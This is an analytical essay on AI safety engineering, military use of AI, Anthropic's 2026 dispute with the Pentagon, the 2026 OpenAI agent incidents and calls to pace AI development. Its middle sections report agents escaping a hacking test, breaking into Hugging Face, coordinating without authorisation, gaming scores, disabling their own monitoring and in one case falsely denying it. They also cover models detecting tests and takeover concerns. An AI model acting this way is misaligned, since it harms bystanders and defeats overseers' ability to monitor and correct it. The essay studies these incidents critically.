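A benchmark can show that one model makes fewer mistakes than another, but not whether either is safe enough to help an army choose its targets. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power stations have to show that they are safe enough before anyone uses them. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, both at the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and dropped its standards, with the most dangerous results in military work.

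### How safe is safe enough

Safety engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone and estimate how often each would happen and how severe it would be. They compare the result with a risk threshold, the highest level of risk a society or regulator will accept, and change the design until the risk falls below it. Then they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose in a specific setting.

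Suppose an army wants a program that labels vehicles in drone video. One hazard is that the program labels an ambulance as a military vehicle and an officer orders a strike. If the program makes this mistake with 1 in 1,000 ambulances, and officers overlook 1 in 10 of its mistakes, the army will attack about 1 in 10,000 ambulances it films. The rate could be several times higher, because smoke that confuses the program may confuse the officer too.

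Engineers grade protective systems, such as emergency shutdowns, by how reliably they work when needed. The first two columns below come from Khlaaf and West, and the other two are calculated from those.

| Safety integrity level | Works when needed | Expected failures in 10,000 uses | Failure-free tests needed to show the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% to 99% | 100 to 1,000 | 29 |
| 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 10 to 100 | 299 |
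| 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 1 to 10 | 2,995 |
| 4 | over 99.99% | fewer than 1 | 29,956 |

A system that works 90% of the time fails about 1,000 times in 10,000 uses, while one that works 99.99% of the time fails about once. The higher standard is also much harder to prove. A system with reliability r has a probability of rⁿ of passing n tests in a row. To be 95% confident that a system is at least that reliable, engineers need it to pass enough tests in a row that rⁿ is below 0.05, so n must be greater than ln 0.05 ÷ ln r. The tests also have to resemble real use, and wartime conditions are difficult to reproduce.

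The threshold depends on what people will tolerate. Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial nuclear power. In 1981 Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should never expose a person to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. Among a million people, the limit is 100 deaths a year and the target is one death a century. (The passage Khlaaf and West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times higher.) Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let society decide which to accept.

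Khlaaf and West complain that governments have agreed on no such thresholds for AI, which leaves companies to choose their own. But their nuclear example is less clear-cut than they suggest. Starr's figures were a proposal from an engineer who had worked to commercialise nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document they cite on safety goals dates from 1983, about 25 years after the first American nuclear power station opened. The history shows that a country can set explicit limits during an arms race, but not that it will do so before the technology is in use.

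### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West use the term "safety revisionism" for the replacement of established terms and methods with looser ones. Their best example is the safety case, which engineers traditionally use to show that a system meets a threshold set beforehand. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead referred to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". A company that sets its target from the safety case can pick one it already knows it can meet. Company frameworks also refer to showing that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or stating an acceptable probability.

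Red-teaming has also changed meaning. In computer security it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI developers often red-team a model with no particular use in mind. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no general test for "vehicles".

These examples show that the meanings of the words have changed, but not that anyone changed them to mislead, since fields often borrow one another's terms. Khlaaf and West warn that an official could approve a dangerous system because a company's "safety case" sounds like the traditional kind. They do not identify a case where this happened.

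Their dismissal of alignment research conflicts with their own definition of safety. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, "including due to the system intent itself". Stopping a targeting program from pursuing the wrong goal, as alignment researchers try to do, fits that definition.

Khlaaf later discussed these criticisms on a podcast, Computer Says Maybe's *The AI Safety Circus*. The producers' summary calls the industry's safety benchmarks a "sham" and says their statistics mean nothing at best and at worst prove that language models are unsafe. Saying they mean nothing is too harsh, since a good result on a test that closely resembles the intended use is still evidence.

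### Did talk of an arms race lower standards?

Khlaaf and West also argue that AI developers and safety organisations used a supposed arms race with China, and speculation about existential risk, to justify adopting military AI faster and with weaker safeguards. Much of their evidence consists of articles, such as one that Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote on keeping America's AI advantage. Such articles are evidence that influential people talked about a race, but not that the Pentagon relaxed a test in response.

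The Pentagon's own conduct is better evidence for the argument about speed. Its Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence, but it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and the Pentagon published few details of how that unit would test systems. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy supports the argument more directly. In it, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

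The evidence about existential risk is much weaker. Khlaaf and West quote Vice-President JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance was dismissing safety worries to argue for speed, and he did not invoke extinction. Khlaaf and West reply that speculative talk had already separated the word "safety" from its practical meaning, which made it easier to dismiss. That is possible, but they offer no evidence that such talk influenced Vance or the Pentagon.

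Khlaaf and West's examples from Gaza show what can go wrong without proper testing. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, although such models are known to perform poorly in that language. Another program estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone data, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Neither example shows that AI companies' definitions of safety influenced the Israeli army. Khlaaf and West also say that systems now in use fall far below accepted standards, but they don't give a measured failure rate for any of them.

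Their claim that neural networks cannot solve problems outside the training data is out of date, since the mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict it. Those proofs are still a poor guide to reliability in battle, where no program checks each step.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in contracts. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

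In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The argument about weapons resembles a safety engineer's, except that it lacks a threshold for acceptable reliability. The court's account of the negotiations mentions no failure rate that Anthropic would have accepted.

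On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March.

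Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, wrote a four-page memo to justify the designation. He warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael later said that Anthropic had wanted officers to call the company in real time when they needed an exception to its limits. If so, the Pentagon had a practical reason to object, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission.

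In its *Brief of Petitioner*, filed in April 2026, Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It objected that Hegseth had applied an anti-sabotage law to an American company because of the company's public statements and its position in contract talks.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the first law covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic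 the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

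The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, though the judges disagreed about whether Hegseth had violated the Constitution. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so, but Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law remains in effect.

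Safety engineers would agree with Katsas and Rao that an unpredictable black box is a hazard. But the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors are also unpredictable black boxes, including those from Google, which had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. An engineer would therefore demand the same evidence from every supplier. In the government's argument to Judge Lin, Anthropic differed from the other suppliers because the Pentagon did not trust it.

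### Whether Anthropic's limits were too narrow

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. A group can oppose the government's punishment of a company without thinking the company's limits were adequate.

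Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to call the first one a potential saboteur.

Khlaaf and West wrote before the dispute, but their argument implies that Anthropic should have refused more. They object to using general-purpose models for intelligence work and for advising officers on targets, even when a person makes the final decision. A mistranslated phone call can put someone on a target list, and the officer who approves the strike may never see the original words. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare did not cover such errors, and its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

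Khlaaf and West also object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Hegseth made a similar objection when he wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. But Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on limits in public, whereas Hegseth claimed the decision for the executive branch. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't set a risk threshold either, since a use can be lawful even if the system performs it badly.

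### Systems that nobody can fully specify

CNAS argues that traditional testing is not enough for these models. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can look for such errors in conventional software by tracing its explicit rules, but they cannot do the same with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers set during training.

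CNAS treats misalignment as a defence problem separate from ordinary unreliability. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, they found that the program had learned only to go right. Greater ability makes an unreliable system better, but it can make a misaligned one worse, because a program that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them.

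This undermines reliability estimates based on the number of successful tests. If the coin had stayed in the same place, even thirty thousand successful runs would have revealed nothing about the program's real goal. Some models also appear to recognise when they are being tested. In some 2025 evaluations, responses from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. Failure rates measured in the laboratory may therefore be much lower than those on the battlefield.

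CNAS recommends realistic test environments, at least two independent suppliers for sensitive work, and exercises that assume a model is working against its operators and check whether other safeguards would contain it. These exercises resemble what safety engineers do when they assume that a valve will fail and ask what happens next. CNAS does not conclude that the military should stop testing or using these models. It had funding from Coefficient Giving, a major donor to AI safety research, but its technical argument does not depend on who paid for it.

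Khlaaf and West draw a stricter conclusion from the same difficulty. Engineers cannot assess a system's safety "in general" because the possible hazards are endless, so they need to know what the system is for and where people will use it. If a developer cannot specify this, or cannot show that the risk is below the threshold, engineers hold that nobody should use the system where a failure could kill.

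An army might reply that it also arms soldiers, whose behavior it cannot fully specify either. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. One flawed model can also repeat the same mistake in every unit that uses it. But ignoring human performance could lead to more deaths if it means banning a program that misidentifies fewer ambulances than tired analysts do under the same conditions.

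The engineers' rule is most convincing for weapons that select and attack targets without human control, a use for which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon have Claude. The rule still allows a general-purpose model to do a narrow job that engineers can specify and test, such as translating repair manuals for mechanics who check the result. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models. These could set maximum failure rates for particular military tasks.

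## The 2026 agent incidents: rogue AI or company negligence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many headlines said the agents had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf and other critics replied that OpenAI had run a dangerous test carelessly, and that calling the agents rogue helped OpenAI avoid blame.

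### What OpenAI disclosed

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI explained that the agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and were not supposed to have internet access. They got online anyway, looked for answers and entered Hugging Face's systems. There they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained "limited private data". Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, according to a statement read out in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026).

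Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. The response was quick, but one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that agents were also passing messages to one another, and testing resumed.

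OpenAI took longer to disclose other incidents. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming site. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI knew about the edits for weeks but acknowledged them only after Reuters reported them. It explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". In June, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

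Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that in September OpenAI introduced a process for reporting such cases and published six of them. By 16 October it had published 19, most from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the latest four included two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months.

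### One break-in, described two ways

If the break-in at Hugging Face was an escape, the model's behavior is the main explanation for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) defends the phrase "gone rogue" because the agents acted "without the knowledge or approval of any human", though it adds that the model itself never left OpenAI's computers. Nobody at OpenAI chose the attack, so it is hard to know whom to blame. A court hearing a negligence claim usually asks whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm, and OpenAI could argue that agents had never done anything like this before. The remedy would be alignment research, better ways of shutting models down and perhaps limits on their capabilities.

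Other writers attribute the same event to human decisions. Anirudh Dinesh, of Northeastern University's Burnes Center, calls it "a sequence of poor decisions made by humans" in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*. The computer scientist Talia Ringer argues that companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build" (Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*). Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, told the New York Times in October that companies are responsible when they fail to follow standard cybersecurity protocols, according to AI Now Institute's *Press* page. On this account, whoever approved the test and left out the safeguards is to blame. Hugging Face could claim its costs from OpenAI under ordinary law, and the fix would be isolated test environments, constant monitoring and outside inspection.

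Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told PBS that a researcher whose worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) escaped onto the internet would "definitely be in a lot of trouble". An American jury did convict a graduate student, Robert Morris, in 1990 over a worm that did far more damage than he had intended. But Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, though poorly, to keep its agents offline. The comparison therefore supports suing OpenAI for damages more than prosecuting it.

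OpenAI's timeline weakens the defence that it could not have foreseen the harm. A team saw an agent get online in May, so OpenAI could have foreseen that agents trained to hack might get online again and hurt someone. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks existing law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, but that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control" (Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*).

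One legal approach would avoid the choice between the two descriptions. Matthew Khoriaty, who was about to start a fellowship in AI safety, told a reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that the law could treat AI companies "like people who are managing dangerous animals". In many countries, a tiger's keeper has to pay for the harm it does even if the keeper took every reasonable precaution. Under a rule like that, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI could not defend itself by saying the agents had surprised it.

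### Whether the word "rogue" protects companies

Dinesh compares the AI companies to the makers of Listerine, who sold mouthwash in the 1920s by giving bad breath a frightening medical name, "halitosis". Sales rose from $115,000 in 1922 to more than $8 million in 1929. In Dinesh's view, AI companies describe engineering failures in the language of science fiction, which makes their products seem powerful and their mistakes impossible to understand.

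Dinesh's best evidence is how OpenAI presented the agents' notes. OpenAI printed "plain language" versions beside the originals, and a string of clipped phrases ending in "Yet goal solution" became a first-person reflection about "my goal". Someone who reads only the plain-language version will find more personality in it than the original contains.

But much of the "rogue" language came from journalists, as Newport shows in a collection of early coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* has since advised reporters against it. In its August account, OpenAI calls the models "misaligned", says the incident "should never have occurred" and lists many of its own failures. Dinesh and Ringer also offer no evidence that people who read about rogue AI blame the companies less. Readers might well blame the companies more, for failing to control their models.

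The way OpenAI classified the incidents is better evidence that descriptions matter, because describing one of them as a model's behaviour rather than a breach helped to keep it private. OpenAI treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident, so it followed an established procedure and told the public. It treated the edits to the German wiki as misalignment and did not disclose them. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment. The people who ran the wiki needed to know what had happened whichever label OpenAI used.

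### What negligence does not explain

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that OpenAI may have botched its test environment and that the AI was, in a sense, only doing what it was told, but argues that anyone who calls the event something other than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. A flawed test environment would explain how the AI was able to act as it did, but not why it tried to.

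OpenAI's records support this reply. Agents with access to the same message board behaved differently: some produced text calling the hacking "clearly unethical" and took no part in it, while others noted that Hugging Face was probably off limits and went ahead. Many already had the answer to their task but kept going for days to satisfy a second condition that OpenAI's scoring did not check, so the break-in did nothing for their scores. Poor security made the hacking possible for all of these agents, but it cannot explain why only some of them took part.

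Khlaaf argues that OpenAI had trained the agents to behave this way, building them to hack and work together and then setting them an impossible task. OpenAI partly agrees. It identified four patterns behind the incident: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

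OpenAI was less certain about where the patterns came from. Attempts at complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run and had earned rewards, which "may have contributed" to what the model did later. The company also believes that the unauthorised messages came from training agents to work in teams. If these explanations are right, OpenAI's decisions help explain both why the agents attacked Hugging Face and how they were able to. But nobody at OpenAI chose this result, and its engineers could not have learned from ordinary security practice how to train a model that gives up on an impossible task.

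OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not run on these evaluations, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had also left out the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, which in a later experiment made agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident goes slightly too far. A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, which OpenAI had already failed to do with what its team saw in May.

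Some people who deny that the agents went rogue also understate what the agents did. The journalist Eoin Higgins writes in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that AI cannot take independent actions and that the agents do not appear to have been restricted from hacking outside servers. But in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had put restrictions in place, and the agents took a long series of steps that no person had ordered. For safety purposes, those steps were independent actions, whether or not a machine can want anything.

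The descriptions of the incident as rogue AI and as company negligence are compatible, and many people accept both. According to Live Science, the incident showed considerable autonomy as well as a security failure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety laboratory Apollo Research, told Scientific American, "You’re building the AI. You have to be able to contain it." Khlaaf rejects the idea that models have intentions, but she pointed out that a company that believed they did should have been more careful. OpenAI's failure to monitor its agents is harder to excuse the more dangerous it thought they were.

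On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Carelessness can't fully explain these incidents if the company doesn't know what it should have done differently.

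### Do the incidents refute the sceptics?

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, David Futrelle (2026) compared the summer's news to finding a cockroach in the kitchen, since the first one is rarely alone. After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta reported one such case. About 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident.

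Futrelle also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that later groups of agents would hide their tracks better, or that companies would cover up such problems, so there might not be another warning this clear.

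The incidents show that AI agents can cooperate in a harmful plan that nobody gave them. They are weaker evidence for Cotra's estimate, because nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. The agents also got in one another's way. Khlaaf told PBS that the investigators had speculated from the agents' messages without seeing the system logs.

Khlaaf is hard to describe as a denier, because she accepts that a badly built AI system could run out of control with catastrophic results, as the Chernobyl nuclear reactor did. In her view, its builders would be negligent, but the failure would not make the system intelligent. She and Futrelle disagree about how to describe the danger, but both want governments to regulate AI companies.

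### What regulators and OpenAI did next

In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had opened the inquiry that summer and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported.

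The inquiry fits the description of the incidents as company negligence. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company promised with what it did, without deciding whether a model has goals. Timnit Gebru asked for something similar on 1 October, when she called for companies to be liable under existing laws and described the companies' own proposals as "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry (Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). But consumer law may not fit the break-ins well, because Hugging Face and the Australian government were bystanders whom OpenAI had not misled about a product.

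Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported that by November the government was planning a crackdown on AI. The government would be treating the breach as a company's failure if it set rules on security and prompt notification, and as a loss of control if it limited models' capabilities.

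After the Hugging Face break-in, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). When the wiki incident became public, the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether it proved the need for mandatory rules. Such rules would require companies to report incidents whether they blamed the model or their own staff. Others responded to the incidents by calling for a slowdown in AI development.

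OpenAI's changes fit both explanations. It isolated its test environments more strictly, extended its monitoring and told staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Khlaaf and Milanov had accused it of neglecting these precautions. It also began training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, which makes sense only if the models' behaviour was part of the problem.

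OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but Khlaaf did not count this as a proper audit. She wants AI companies to face audits like those in aviation, nuclear power and finance, in which the company cannot choose its auditor or decide what the auditor sees.

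## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

The 2023 pause letter came from a campaign group, and no general pause followed. In 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for a way to slow AI development, and within weeks several chief executives backed the idea. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, who had long complained about the industry's haste, distrusted the proposals. They thought the companies were advertising their products and writing rules to suit themselves. Others questioned whether the companies should set the pace.

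### What employees and executives proposed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The employees wrote that the companies believed they could be close to it, and that nobody could easily predict how much it would speed up AI development, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

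The employees wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

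Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was now speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with China. Within hours, Altman made the same promise about evaluators.

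Amodei still thought the 2023 letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That is a fair point about technical research, but the Future of Life Institute also wanted to use the pause to write safety rules, appoint auditors and set up regulators. None of this required a stronger model, and Amodei was asking for much the same things in 2026.

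Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary by the commentator Michael Parekh (Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), and would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
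- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a release or a training run;
- outside evaluators inside each company;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to build its successor;
- a halt to training or deployment at set levels of capability if safety and security have not kept up.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to commercial pressure. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work.

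Such a rule would delay the next model by d(1 − 1/k) days, where d is the length of the wait in days and k is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If k were 2, a 14-day wait would delay the next model by 7 days, and a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by 30 to 45. The real figures are probably lower, because researchers could go on using the old model. The delay can never exceed the wait itself, so a 14-day wait hardly matters while each generation takes many months. It would matter much more if AI shortened a generation to a few weeks, which Amodei wants to prevent.

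Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them as freely as Google dropped its list of refused uses.

On 29 September, between the two essays, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally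 binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres that day and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

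On 3 December, the White House said the six companies would form their safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle what the auditors should check. Safety engineers such as Heidy Khlaaf would object both to hiring auditors before the standards are set and to letting the companies choose them.

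### Do warnings sell AI?

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe are good for business. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that a company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful that technology is. Gebru told Democracy Now! on 1 October that technology leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing faulty and unreliable ones (Goodman).

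In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Few outsiders could try the model, so Anthropic could easily have exaggerated its claims. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found less clear evidence that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws, which is a large part of what the selected organisations needed it for.

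The warning had substance, though it could also serve as good advertising. Anthropic's sacrifice was also fairly short. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos, it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

An AI company can suffer for warning about its own systems. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, when Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, the government tried to shut the company out of federal work, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement it had refused. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in November, in *AISN #86*, that AI companies also face lawsuits over loss of control. A company that has publicly warned that its agents might escape will have trouble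 arguing in court that an escape was unforeseeable.

Investors seem to have taken the warnings calmly. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, although it had warned of existential risks to humanity in its filing. The sale shows that such a warning need not deter investors, but not that it attracted them. Companies list dangers in these filings partly because shareholders can sue over omissions. The shares fell below their offer price the week before Amodei's second essay and were up about 8% on the morning of the essay, though the rise could have had many causes.

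The argument is stronger as a claim about effects than about motives, and it fits executives better than their staff. A signature on "Pacing the Frontier" is weak evidence of sincerity by itself, since two of the largest employers endorsed the letter. Resignations are better evidence because people give something up when they resign, and researchers have left leading companies after disagreements about catastrophic risk. Private statements matter too. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. These fears would make a poor sales pitch, which suggests the employees are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

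### Who would gain from the rules

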